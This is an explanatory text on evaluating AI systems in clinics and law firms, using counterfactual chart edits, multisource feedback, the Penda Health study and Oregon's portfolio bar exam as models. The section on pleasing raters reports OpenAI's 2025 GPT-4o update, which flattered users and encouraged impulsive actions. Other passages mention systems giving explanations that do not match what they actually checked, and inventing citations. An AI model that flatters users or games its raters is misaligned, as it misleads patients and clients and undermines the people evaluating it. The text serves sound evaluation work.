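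The system recommends renewal. When asked why, it responds that the patient's potassium is normal. When asked what would have changed the recommendation, it cites a potassium above 5.5. A resident would get a good mark for these answers.

The evaluator copies the chart and changes Monday's result to 6.3, at which point most doctors would stop the drug and see the patient urgently. Before running anything, she has two clinicians confirm that the right recommendation is now different, since Xu's edits show how easily a change can leave the old answer defensible. She also makes a copy with a harmless change, to 4.6. Then she runs each version 50 times in a test copy of the system, with the settings the clinic uses, and checks the log to see which parts of the record it opened. Her results might look like this:

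| Monday's potassium | Runs recommending renewal | Runs that opened Monday's result |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 (original) | 49 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| 4.6 (harmless change) | 50 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| 6.3 (dangerous change) | 31 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The first two rows show that the recommendation hardly varies by chance, so the potassium result caused the drop to 31. But in those 31 runs the system still recommended a drug that could kill her. The log shows that in 30 of them it never opened Monday's result and took "her potassium is normal" from last month's note. In the 20 runs where it did open the result, it recommended renewal only once.

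The system seems to know what a potassium of 6.3 means, so asking it more questions about potassium wouldn't have found the fault. The clinic can require the software to fetch the latest blood results before the model makes a recommendation, then repeat the test, since the configuration has changed. The evaluator should also read the transcript of the one run in which the system opened the result and still recommended renewal.

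An evaluator can use the log to find out whether a system cited a result it never received, in which case its explanation is wrong. But the log doesn't show whether a result the system opened affected its recommendation. Even if the recommendation changes when the potassium value does, the explanation may not be faithful, because the system may be responding to the "high" flag that the laboratory prints beside the number. The evaluator can check this by removing the flag and running the chart again.

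One patient isn't enough, so the clinic needs a set of such pairs. *MamaBench* (2026) provides 217 for maternal and child health, each with a minimal change that shifts the diagnosis, such as a different symptom or risk factor. It defines *diagnostic fixation* as getting the original case right and then giving the same diagnosis for the changed one. To score pairs like these, *MamaReason* (2026) uses a failure rate that counts only those in which the model got the original right:

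failure rate = PF ÷ (PP + PF)

Here PP is the number of pairs in which the system got both cases right, and PF is the number in which it got only the original right. If the prescription system handles 40 original charts correctly but fails on the changed versions of 10 of them, its failure rate is 25%. Some pairs should start with a dangerous potassium level and change it to a safe one. Otherwise, a system that stops every prescription could score perfectly on the changed charts.

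A law firm can do the same with a contract. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) gives the example of a clause under which employees "shall receive overtime pay" at one and a half times their regular rate after 40 hours a week. In the altered version, employees "may receive overtime compensation as determined by management", which violates US federal overtime law. If a contract-review system approves both versions and cites the overtime statute each time, the citations are not evidence that it applied the statute.

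The firm can also keep the facts fixed and change the law. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) has a model reason about the same case under two different legal authorities and checks whether the verdict changes. Two authorities can legitimately lead to the same outcome, so the test is clearer when the correct verdicts differ. Another version replaces the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and leaves the surrounding text unchanged. If the model then picks a different holding, it was relying at least partly on the name, and a lawyer should check how it handles cases too obscure for it to recognise.

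## Collecting feedback on AI from patients, nurses and colleagues

An evaluator who edits charts and reruns the system on them finds only the faults she thought to test for, while people who deal with the system every day come across others. A receptionist may know that patients keep phoning because the last question in the chat confuses them, but the chat log won't show those calls. Medicine collects this kind of knowledge about doctors through multisource feedback, in which colleagues, other staff and patients each fill in a questionnaire.

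### How colleagues and patients rate a doctor

British doctors must periodically show the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses them, that they are still fit to practise. The GMC developed one questionnaire for patients and another for colleagues. *GMC Multi-Source Feedback Study* (Campbell, Hill and colleagues, 2012) tested both on 1,065 doctors, using forms from about 17,000 colleagues and 30,000 patients.

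Patients rate the doctor from "poor" to "very good" on seven points, such as politeness, listening and explaining treatment. They also say whether the doctor is honest and whether they would happily see her again. Colleagues rate 15 areas, including diagnosis, prescribing, record keeping and working within one's limitations, and then say whether the doctor is fit to practise. Colleagues can also answer "don't know", and more than a quarter did on some questions.

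In the study, each doctor named up to 20 colleagues, half of them doctors, and arranged for 45 consecutive patients to receive the patient form. A survey company collected the forms and sent the doctor a report to discuss with a supportive colleague. Under the GMC's *Guidance on supporting information for revalidation guide*, doctors must choose the colleagues who give feedback "impartially" and be ready to explain their choice.

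Ramsey, Wenrich and colleagues (1993), in *Use of Peer Ratings to Evaluate Physician Performance*, estimated that a stable score takes 11 colleagues. Campbell and colleagues put it at 15 colleagues or 34 patients, for a reliability of 0.70. That means roughly 70% of the variation in doctors' average scores comes from differences between the doctors and the rest from who happened to rate them. The reliability of an average depends on the number of raters, *n*, and the reliability of a single rating, *r*:

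reliability of the average = *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Working backwards from a reliability of 0.70 gives about 0.13 for one colleague's form and about 0.06 for one patient's, so a single patient's rating provides almost no information about how a doctor compares with others.

The figure of 34 is the number of patients needed to tell doctors apart. It doesn't apply to an AI system, because a clinic with one intake system has no others to compare it with. The clinic wants to know about failures, and if the system confuses one patient in 50, there is an even chance that a sample of 34 will include no confused patients.

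### Generous, biased and hand-picked raters

Patients rate doctors very generously. Campbell, Roberts and colleagues' *Factors associated with variability in the assessment of UK doctors' professionalism* reports from the same survey that the average patient score was 4.80 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.12. A chatbot that scored 4.5 on this form would be two and a half standard deviations below the average doctor, even though its score would look excellent on its own.

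Scores also depend on who fills in the form. Doctors scored higher when more of their patients were white, were seeing their usual doctor or thought the visit very important. Psychiatrists scored about one standard deviation below general practitioners. Colleagues who worked with a doctor every day or week tended to give higher ratings than those who seldom worked with that doctor. It is unclear from the study how much of this was bias and how much was real difference in performance. Either way, two clinics could give the same AI system different scores because they serve different patients.

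Letting doctors choose their raters may matter most when a doctor is doing badly. Archer and McAvoy (2011), in *Factors that might undermine the validity of patient and multi-source feedback*, studied British doctors whose employers or others had referred them for assessment because of possible problems. Colleagues' ratings put 28% of these doctors below satisfactory. Counting only the raters nominated by the referring body raised the figure to 50%. Patients' ratings put only one of the doctors below average.

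Ramsey and colleagues found that the method of choosing raters made little difference, and *Assessing anaesthesiology and intensive care specialty physicians* repeats that view. Their finding and Archer and McAvoy's could both be right. Ramsey's doctors were not under suspicion, so they had less reason to avoid critics, while a referring body may pick people who already have complaints. But an evaluator collects feedback mainly to catch the bad cases, and Archer and McAvoy's result is more relevant to those.

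AI vendors usually propose who will rate their product. A vendor may suggest calling three satisfied hospitals, or survey the staff who volunteered for the pilot. The clinic should instead ask every nurse on the rota and a series of consecutive patients, including those who gave up halfway through the chat.

### Who can see what

The GMC's forms are about the doctor as a whole. People who come across an AI system's work usually see only one part of it, so the questions for each person should be about the part they see. The table covers the clinic's intake system and the law firm's system for drafting demand letters.

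| Who | What they can see | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The chat, and what happened afterwards | What was confusing, wrong or missing? |
| Duty nurse | Alerts and handovers, but not the chats that raised none | Which alerts were needless? Who should have triggered one? |
| Clinician who receives the summary | The summary and the patient | What did you have to correct or add? |
| Pharmacist | Prescriptions and what the patient collects | Did the list of medicines match? |
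| Client owed money | The invoices, the payments and the letter | Is the sum right? Did you mention a dispute that the letter ignores? |
| Business that receives the letter | The letter and its own payment records | What do you dispute, and why? |
| Court staff | Only what the firm files if it sues | Which papers did you send back, and for what reason? |

The business that receives the letter is the party most likely to check the arithmetic, though it also has an obvious reason to complain. The firm doesn't need to send it a survey, because a lawyer can sort the replies to a hundred letters by the point in dispute and check each claim against the file.

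A short questionnaire for the intake system could look like the one below. Every question allows the answer "can't tell", and every form records the chat's number and the system version.

*Patient, after seeing the clinician*

1. Was any question in the chat hard to understand? Which one?
2. Was there something you wanted to mention but didn't get the chance to?
3. Did the clinician correct anything you read in the chat?

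*Patient, by phone a week later*

4. Have you had to get help elsewhere for the same problem? What did they find?

*Clinician*

5. What did the patient tell you that belonged in the summary?
6. What in the summary was wrong?
7. Should the system have alerted the nurse about this patient? Did it?

*Duty nurse, at the end of the shift*

8. Which alerts needed no action?
9. Did anyone who had used the chat reach you another way with an emergency?

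None of these questions covers whether people liked the system. The clinic could add one that does, because a system can't help if people refuse to use it. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) goes further and makes clinicians' acceptance of each answer the outcome to measure. Evidence from deployments suggests that acceptance should be kept separate from any judgement of safety.

### Opinions, errors and outcomes at Penda Health

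The most useful comparison comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks clinicians' notes in the background. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for something the clinician must look at before continuing. In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits between the two groups.

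| Source | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey of clinicians with the tool (36 of 57 replied) | All said it improved their care, 75% "substantially" |
| Clinicians' thumbs up or down | 94.5% up, among the one response in eight that they rated |
| Physicians who graded notes without knowing who had the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with it |
| Phone calls to patients after eight days | 3.8% not feeling better with the tool, 4.3% without, a difference that could be chance |
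| Staff safety reports | 12 in ten weeks, none of which found that the tool's advice had caused harm |

The clinicians thought the tool helped, and the independent physicians agreed, which is decent evidence that staff approval can be informative. But the physicians' ratings also have weaknesses. They graded the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in record keeping rather than care. Two physicians who graded the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI also paid for the study and employed several of its authors.

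Clinicians' ratings gave no sign that they weren't acting on the warnings. At the start of the rollout, clinicians with AI Consult left red warnings unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. Yet even in the first two weeks, about 87% of their ratings were thumbs up. Penda found the problem by checking its logs and shadowing clinicians, and learned that the software was often too slow. After it fixed the delays and coached the staff, the share of visits with unresolved red warnings fell to 20%.

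The safety reports missed far more. The study's figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in roughly half of the visits they graded, while staff across all the clinics filed 12 reports. Many of the errors were presumably minor, and safety reports are meant for harm and near misses, but a low number of reports doesn't mean that errors were rare.

Patients' behaviour was a misleading guide to the quality of prescribing. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they wanted. They ran this analysis after seeing the data, so it needs repeating, but their explanation is plausible, since patients with colds sometimes want antibiotics they don't need.

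A later randomised trial of nearly 10,000 encounters also found better ratings without clear evidence of better outcomes. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that six Kenyan family physicians judged diagnoses and treatment plans to be better when clinicians used the tool. Treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, fell by 23%, but there were too few for the trial to rule out chance. One of the trial's researchers estimated that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. A single clinic will never enrol that many, so it will have to rely on expert review of its cases.

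### What satisfaction measures

Other recent studies help show what people are rating when they say they are satisfied. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a trial in which 2,164 outpatients either dealt with nurses alone or mostly talked to an audio chatbot, with a nurse stepping in when the system detected uncertainty. Average satisfaction was 3.91 with the chatbot and 3.39 without. Patients with the chatbot also had to repeat themselves less and got upset less often. But ratings of factual accuracy and safety did not differ significantly, and the system failed to flag 6 of 40 responses that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful.

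The patients were right, since they were the best judges of whether someone was making them repeat themselves. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) likewise reports that patients valued an AI care agent's patience and availability. The Boston patients also had a better opinion of AI after chatting with AMIE, but none of them could have known whether AMIE had missed a question a good doctor would have asked.

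Staff who rate an AI tool often seem to be rating the time it saves them. *The Daily Dose* (2026) surveyed physicians, nurses and trainees who received daily AI summaries of their cancer patients. Those who thought the tool saved them more time were more satisfied, although some had noticed inaccuracies. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), 100 users rated a record-search tool 4 out of 5 for quality on average, and some said it saved them 5 to 15 minutes per patient, but nobody checked their answers against the logs. Physicians may also judge sources poorly. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found that their satisfaction with answers to real clinical questions did not track the accuracy or relevance of the literature cited.

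Nurses' views are the largest gap. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education* that earlier research had mostly covered the technology or the experiences of physicians and patients. That's a pity, because a duty nurse is often the first to find out that an alert was wrong.

### When a system learns to please its raters

A doctor who wants better ratings can become more charming, but she will change only so much, whereas a developer can train a model directly on people's approval. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

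OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't prove that the ratings alone were responsible.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval had already helped to shape the model, so using it again to justify the release was unlikely to reveal a fault it had introduced.

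A clinic could repeat this on a small scale. Suppose a patient types that his chest pain is "probably just indigestion". He may prefer a system that agrees with him to one that asks four more questions and alerts a nurse. If the vendor adjusts the prompt each month to raise the patient score, those questions may disappear. The contract should therefore say which ratings the vendor may use for training or tuning. The clinic should judge each new version on evidence the vendor hasn't tuned it to, such as fresh simulated emergencies.

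### Feedback an evaluator can act on

Questionnaires miss some harms because neither patients nor clinicians notice them. NPR describes a four-month-old boy in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose. AI Consult flagged his fast heart rate, so the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, listened to his heart and heard what turned out to be a congenital defect. She said she would otherwise have sent him home. If the tool had stayed green, his parents would probably have left satisfied, and Njeri would have had no reason to press thumbs down. To find omissions like this, the clinic needs clinicians to review a random sample of cases in which nobody complained.

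Reports about a particular encounter are much stronger evidence than general opinions, because someone can check them. One of Penda's 12 safety reports concerned a baby with low oxygen who died. The logs showed that AI Consult had raised several red alerts, but during those early weeks the alerts were not reliably visible, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. A satisfaction score could not have revealed that fault. Clinicians' written comments were similarly specific. One clinician complained that the tool gave red warnings about injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. An evaluator can quickly turn that comment into a test case.

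Patients' answers are also good evidence about things only they can know, such as whether they understood a question or felt pressured to answer it. Nobody should overrule a patient on these points just because the transcript reads well.

Even an accurate report can look trivial on its own. If the intake system leaves blood thinners out of one summary in 40, a clinician who reads ten summaries a week will see the mistake about once a month and may blame a forgetful patient. Twelve such clinicians will together see it about three times a week. The clinic needs one person to read all the forms, group them by fault and system version, and read the transcripts. That person should also know the total number of chats, since three reports from 120 chats are much more worrying than three from 5,000.

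## Grading a portfolio of legal work

Since May 2024, law graduates in Oregon have been able to skip the bar exam and qualify largely through the Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination, in which bar examiners grade work the candidates did in their jobs. Judging this work requires legal knowledge. A client who is owed money can tell her law firm that a demand letter claims the wrong sum, but she probably can't tell whether it applies the right interest rule.

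### How the Oregon examination works

A candidate first finds an employer and a supervising attorney, who can't be a close relative. The Oregon State Bar gives her a provisional licence, and she works under supervision for at least 675 hours, earning at least the salary other recent law graduates get. She also has to complete some training, show that she knows the rules of professional conduct, and build a portfolio of eight written work products, two client interactions and two negotiations. The bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Handbook for Provisional Licensees* (2026) advises candidates to plan around the portfolio, because everyone so far has exceeded 675 hours while finishing it.

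The writing can be anything lawyers normally produce, such as a memo, a motion, a contract or a letter to a client, as long as it applies legal rules to facts. Each piece must cover at least one legal issue that the others don't, and three must be at least 1,500 words. The candidate gets the client's consent, removes names and places, and states on a cover sheet whom the document was for, how she did the research and who helped her. Her supervisor attests that the piece reflects enough of her own work for examiners to judge her by it, and that the legal analysis is correct to the best of the supervisor's knowledge.

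Candidates may start from a template or an AI draft, which Oregon calls a foundation document. The candidate uploads it alongside her own version and highlights what she changed. Only the words she added or customised count towards the 1,500. According to Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Regulations for Portfolio Submission and Grading* (2025), examiners assess both her edits and her skill in choosing suitable template language, and don't mark her down for borrowing. They are sometimes wary of a routine document submitted without a foundation document, presumably because few lawyers write routine documents from scratch.

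The supervisor observes the candidate's client meetings and real negotiations, or reads the exchange if it took place in writing, and fills in a rubric. The candidate adds her own account of how it went. An examiner who wasn't there reads both and decides whether they would let the candidate handle that kind of interaction unsupervised. The Oregon State Bar borrowed this kind of entrustment decision from medicine, but its examiners may never have met the candidate.

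After 350 hours, the candidate must submit a halfway portfolio with at least three pieces of work, so that she gets feedback before submitting the final portfolio. Since January 2026, candidates may include at most six pieces in their first submission. Oregon State Bar's *New Submission Grading System* (2025) explains that candidates who submitted all twelve pieces at once were especially likely to make mistakes such as leaving in confidential names.

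Examiners hold at least four grading sessions a year. They calibrate their scoring on sample documents, then grade the candidates' work anonymously, using rubrics the bar has already published. At least two examiners grade each piece of writing when reasonably possible. In the rubric from Oregon State Bar (2024), a document qualifies only if it reaches minimum competence on every applicable element, so a strong element can't make up for a weak one. Oregon State Bar lets candidates replace work that doesn't qualify as many times as they need to, but each replacement must be a new piece of work, not a corrected version.

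### Results, and who judges elsewhere

ABA Journal's *As new licensure pathways crop up, how are they doing?* gives figures from the bar examiners' annual report. Between August 2024 and October 2025, examiners assessed 1,333 pieces of work. Of these, 1,080 (81%) met the standard, 156 (12%) did not qualify and 97 (7%) were rejected as inappropriate. Even a useful letter may be rejected if it has too little legal analysis to grade.

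By 5 January 2026, the programme had accepted 194 of 205 applicants. By early 2026, 49 candidates had become fully licensed, which took them between 7 and 18 months, with an average of just under a year. These figures don't give a pass rate, because many of the others were presumably still working on their portfolios.

A candidate needs twelve qualified pieces. If the 81% success rate applied independently to each piece, only about 8% of candidates would get through without replacing any (0.81¹² ≈ 0.08). The examination therefore tests whether someone can eventually produce twelve acceptable pieces with feedback along the way, which seems reasonable for a person who learns from the feedback.

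Deborah Jones Merritt, a law professor who advised on the programme, told ABA Journal that the examiners were "quite confident" that the people they licensed were at least minimally competent. But the figures measure only how examiners rated the work, not how well clients fared afterwards. The Practice's *Practice-Ready Licensing* (2024) cites a study finding that graduates of an older programme in New Hampshire can outperform lawyers who passed a traditional bar exam. The New Hampshire programme is an honours programme, so its students may have been stronger to begin with.

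Supervisors' opinions are weaker evidence still. When California surveyed lawyers who had supervised provisional licensees, more than two-thirds said that candidates' mistakes had caused no problems. But only 32% of the supervisors replied, and 87% said that the candidates had helped them take on more clients, which gave them a reason to be satisfied. The Practice describes independent examiners as a check on supervisors' power over candidates, but the examiners also guard against overly generous assessments by supervisors.

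Other places divide the judging between supervisors and examiners differently. Utah State Bar's *Alternate Pathway* requires 240 hours of supervised practice, which supervisors attest to, and a written exam run by the bar, which tests competence. Nevada is introducing a mandatory combination of exams and supervised practice, so its examiners will also help judge competence. South Dakota lets up to ten law students at a time do 500 hours of public service and submit a portfolio for outside review, although the dean of the state's only law school calls the competence rules "squishy". Arizona relies most on supervisors. Candidates who narrowly failed its bar exam can qualify after two years of supervised practice if the supervisor vouches for their skills and a judge or reputable lawyer from outside the firm also signs. In England and Wales, a solicitor confirms that two years of qualifying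 work experience gave the candidate a chance to develop the required skills, but examiners decide whether the candidate is competent.

### AI work that professionals graded blind

Lawyers have also graded AI's work blind. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including law, write tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

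Those are averages across all 44 occupations, and the published set has only five tasks per occupation, too few to show how the models compare with lawyers. A grader's preference also doesn't show that the work would pass. A grader may prefer the better argued of two briefs even though it misses a filing deadline, or prefer one brief when both are bad.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had law students complete six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and made the students faster at most of the tasks. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some invented material, while those using Vincent AI invented about as little as those without AI.

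These models are now old, but the second study's design would cause the same problem with a newer model. A student may have corrected some of the model's errors and added others of her own, so her final memo doesn't show how good the model's draft was. A firm that wants to know how closely to check a system's drafts has to grade them before anyone edits them.

### A portfolio for a legal AI system

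If the law firm wants to assess its system for drafting demand letters for unpaid business debts, it can keep Oregon's published rubrics, calibration sessions and paired graders, but it shouldn't let the vendor choose the letters.

Oregon's candidates choose what they submit, and the Oregon State Bar suggests that they apply the examiners' rubric to a document before sending it in. Letting people choose is tolerable because producing eight good documents takes them months and a supervisor sees the rest of their work. An AI vendor can generate a thousand letters overnight and submit the best eight. Even if the vendor couldn't choose, unlimited replacements for failed letters would let almost any system pass. A system that wrote competent letters only half the time would need about 16 attempts to collect eight that qualified.

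An examiner who works for neither the vendor nor the team using the system should therefore draw the sample. She needs a log of every matter the system received under its current configuration, including drafts that lawyers threw away and matters the system handed back. Before reading any of the letters, she picks at random within each kind of matter, so that the difficult ones appear. Letters that fail stay in the record.

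The firm also has to reverse the purpose of Oregon's rule on AI drafts, which lets examiners see what the person added, because the firm needs to see what the system did before a person improved it. Its software should save the first draft before anyone can edit it, then log every change and the lawyer's reason, such as a wrong fact, a wrong rule or a matter of taste. The graders mark the untouched draft. The number of edits is a poor substitute for their marks, because a lawyer may rewrite a good paragraph and leave a wrong date uncorrected.

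The firm's lawyers can write letters for the same files, without seeing the system's drafts, so that the graders have something to compare. An assistant puts all the letters into the firm's usual template and removes the authors' names. The graders should also guess whether a lawyer or the system wrote each letter. If they are right as often as the raters in the Boston study of AMIE, their marks may partly reflect their opinion of AI.

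Here is how a portfolio of eight might work. The examiner draws five files that call for a letter and three that the system should hand back to a lawyer. Two outside lawyers grade each item, and a third decides if they disagree. Before anyone reads the drafts, the firm sets the pass rule:

- An item qualifies only if it is at least minimally competent on every element of the rubric that applies.
- At least seven of the eight items must qualify.
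- None may contain a serious error, meaning a wrong sum, a threat the client can't lawfully carry out, an invented authority or a failure to hand a matter back.

The results for the system's drafts might look like this:

| File | First grader | Second grader | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three overdue invoices | Qualified | Qualified | Qualified |
| 2. Contract with its own interest rate | Qualified | Qualified | Qualified |
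| 3. Debtor has paid part of the bill | Qualified | Wrong sum | Not qualified, serious error |
| 4. Two contracts with different payment terms | Qualified | Qualified | Qualified |
| 5. Customer of twenty years | Tone too harsh | Qualified | Qualified |
| 6. Debtor says the goods were faulty | Handed back correctly | Handed back correctly | Qualified |
| 7. Deadline for suing is a week away | Handed back correctly | Handed back correctly | Qualified |
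| 8. Debtor turns out to be an individual | Handed back correctly | Handed back correctly | Qualified |

Seven of the eight items qualify, but the system fails because of the third. The bill in that file was $12,000, with simple interest at 10% a year. The debtor paid $9,000 towards the bill after 73 days, and the system drafted the letter 73 days later. The correct interest is $240 for the first period (12,000 × 0.10 × 73/365) and $60 for the second (3,000 × 0.10 × 73/365), or $300 in all. The system charged interest on the full $12,000 for all 146 days and claimed $480. The first person to grade the letter found it clear and well organised and didn't redo the arithmetic.

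The edit log shows that the supervising lawyer had corrected the figure before the letter went out. If the firm had graded the letters as sent, all eight items would have qualified. Corrections can hide errors in a portfolio of human work too. Oregon's candidates may accept other lawyers' edits, and the supervisor's attestation is the main safeguard against a portfolio that is partly someone else's work. In *New Pathways to Practice* (Pampena, 2026), supervisor Molly Tucker Hasenbank explains that she had to review everything her candidate drafted because her own name and licence were on it. She was right to do so, but a letter she has reviewed is less useful as evidence about the candidate.

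If the lawyer who wrote the comparison letter for the third file made the same mistake, the firm has a second problem, but the system still fails. The firm could use ordinary software to calculate the interest, then draw eight new files and add several with part payments. It should report the first result alongside the second, so that nobody mistakes a pass on a later attempt for a pass on the first.

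Even a portfolio of eight letters with no serious errors would be weak evidence of reliability. A system that makes a serious error in one letter in ten has a 43% chance of producing such a portfolio.

### What the graders can't see

Confidentiality limits how much Oregon's examiners can check. Candidates replace names with descriptions in brackets, such as "[the Plaintiff-Employee]", and the examiners work from the document and its cover sheet, without the client's file. They can judge the reasoning, but they may not be able to tell whether the candidate left out an email that weakens the argument.

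In an AI system's work, this kind of redaction could erase the errors the graders are looking for. If a letter confuses two companies with similar names, replacing both names with "[the debtor]" hides the mistake. The firm could instead show graders the whole file after checking them for conflicts of interest and having them sign confidentiality agreements. If that isn't possible, software can give each real name its own invented replacement and use it consistently in the file and the letter, so that graders can still see any mismatch.

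Oregon also requires the client's consent, even for a document that is already public. A firm that follows this rule should record which clients refuse. If clients with the most sensitive disputes refuse most often, the remaining files will probably be easier than the system's usual work.

Interviews and negotiations are harder to document than letters. Bayley Rea, the candidate whom Tucker supervised, told Pampena that she struggled to find negotiations and sometimes felt she was creating them herself. Candidates who can't find a negotiation can simulate one with each other by email, and the examiners read the transcript. For real negotiations, the examiners rely on forms completed by the candidate, who wants to qualify, and the supervisor, who may want that too.

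An AI system that deals with people in writing has the advantage of leaving a full transcript. With the client's permission, graders can read what the system wrote instead of a supervisor's summary. The firm can also use standardised clients to test interviews, and it can test negotiation by adapting Oregon's email simulation, with a lawyer playing the debtor. Graders would check whether the system told the truth, responded to the debtor's concerns and stayed within the client's instructions. Oregon doesn't require candidates to win, and graders shouldn't mark the system on whether it wins, because a strong case can make a poor negotiator look good.

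None of this applies yet to the system that drafts demand letters, because it can't send anything. The Oregon State Bar doesn't count a simple demand letter as a negotiation. If the firm later lets the system answer debtors' replies, the firm will need a new task description and a new set of graded work.

Graders may also lack the knowledge to spot a mistake. Oregon's candidates work in so many fields that the bar can't always find an examiner who knows a candidate's field. The bar assumes that competent legal work has common characteristics, and relies partly on the supervisor's word that the candidate got the law right. Examiners also check the authorities a candidate cites, and may check more of them if her only research was a Google search.

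Such spot checks are less safe with AI, because a made-up case can look as convincing as a real one. The Oregon State Bar warns candidates that many AI tools still get legal rules and citations wrong. The firm's graders should know debt law and open every authority the system cites. They can use the log to see which documents the system retrieved, but they shouldn't accept the vendor's assurance in place of a supervisor's.

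Even experts who check everything will disagree about some letters. One lawyer might threaten to sue at once, while another might offer instalments to keep a good customer, and both could be right. In *GDPval*, human graders comparing two pieces of work agreed with one another only about 71% of the time. Calibrating graders can reduce disagreement, but it can also train them to adopt one person's taste.

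The firm can limit the problem by separating questions that have a definite answer from questions of judgement. The sum, the deadline and whether a cited case exists all have definite answers, and one proven mistake on any of these is enough to fail a letter. Tone is a question of judgement. In the fifth file, the third lawyer might find the letter harsher than she would have written but still something a competent lawyer would send. If the graders keep disagreeing about tone, the firm should ask its clients how forceful they want their letters to be and put the answer in the system's instructions.

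## How many observed cases are enough

An AI system that makes a serious error in one demand letter in ten can easily produce a portfolio of eight letters with no serious errors, so the law firm needs to grade more than eight. Medical educators have studied for decades how much of a candidate's work assessors should see, and they usually recommend about ten encounters. Ten is reasonable for trainees but far too few for an AI system that will deal with thousands of people.

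### Case specificity

Medical students used to take long written simulations in which they worked through a patient's problem step by step. Examiners expected a good problem-solver to do well on all of them, but a student's performance on one case poorly predicted her performance on the next, even within the same field of medicine. Researchers later found this case specificity in practically every method of assessment. In *The assessment of professional competence*, Van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues (2010) conclude that "one measure is no measure". They explain that case specificity was a surprise because people had thought of competence as something like a personality trait, which stays the same from one situation to another.

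Performance also varies within a case. In *How specific is case specificity?* (2006), Norman, Bordage and colleagues analysed the scores of 6,342 graduating medical students across three Canadian exams, each with about 35 written cases. About 80% of the error in the scores came from students answering one question about a case well and another badly, and much less came from differences between whole cases. In the simulated stroke case, GPT-5.5 likewise made the right decision about one drug but got the dose of another wrong. An evaluator should therefore score several decisions in each encounter. Norman and colleagues found that two or three questions per case worked best for a fixed amount of exam time.

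### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory is a statistical method for finding where differences in scores come from. *Direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS) assessment in diagnostic gastroscopy* (Siau, Crossley and colleagues, 2019) applied it to 10,086 forms on which British assessors had rated 987 trainees examining patients' stomachs with a camera.

| Source of the differences in scores | Share |
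|---|---|
| Trainees' ability | 31% |
| Some assessors being stricter than others | 8% |
| Assessors' opinions of particular trainees | 18% |
| Variation from case to case, including chance | 43% |

The reliability of a trainee's average score is the first share divided by itself plus whatever error is left after averaging. If *a* assessors each watch *c* cases, and the two assessor shares add up to 26, then

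reliability = 31 ÷ (31 + 26/*a* + 43/(*a* × *c*))

Three assessors each watching three cases give a reliability of 31 ÷ (31 + 8.7 + 4.8), or about 0.70, the usual threshold for assessments during training. One assessor watching all nine cases gives only 0.50. Increasing her cases to 20 barely raises the reliability, because her strictness and her opinion of the trainee don't average out. Nine assessors watching one case each give 0.80. Only 12% of the trainees had at least three forms from each of three assessors.

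*CyclicJudge* (2026) splits AI models' scores in much the same way. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, it found that the choice of judging model caused about as much variance as the choice of question for Claude (0.43 and 0.39) and Gemini (0.44 and 0.41). For all five models tested, repeated answers to the same question caused less variance than either. To better estimate an average score, an evaluator should therefore add new cases and a second judge before rerunning old cases.

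### The usual answer for trainees

When every encounter has a different patient and a different assessor, the reliability of the average score is *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of encounters and *r* is the reliability of one encounter. This is the formula for averaging questionnaires in multisource feedback, with encounters in place of raters. If *r* is 0.25, four encounters give a reliability of 0.57, eight give 0.73, and twelve give (12 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.25) = 3 ÷ 3.75 = 0.80. Many examiners regard 0.80 as the minimum. Reaching 0.90 takes 27 encounters.

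Published figures vary a good deal around that. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, give these estimates:

| Testing time | OSCE | Mini-CEX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 hours | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 4 hours | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 8 hours | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The table shows that a fairly unstandardised tool can produce consistent scores if assessors watch enough encounters, but it doesn't prove that the mini-CEX is better, because each column comes from a single study. According to the 2010 review, most workplace tools need 8 to 10 encounters for consistent scores.

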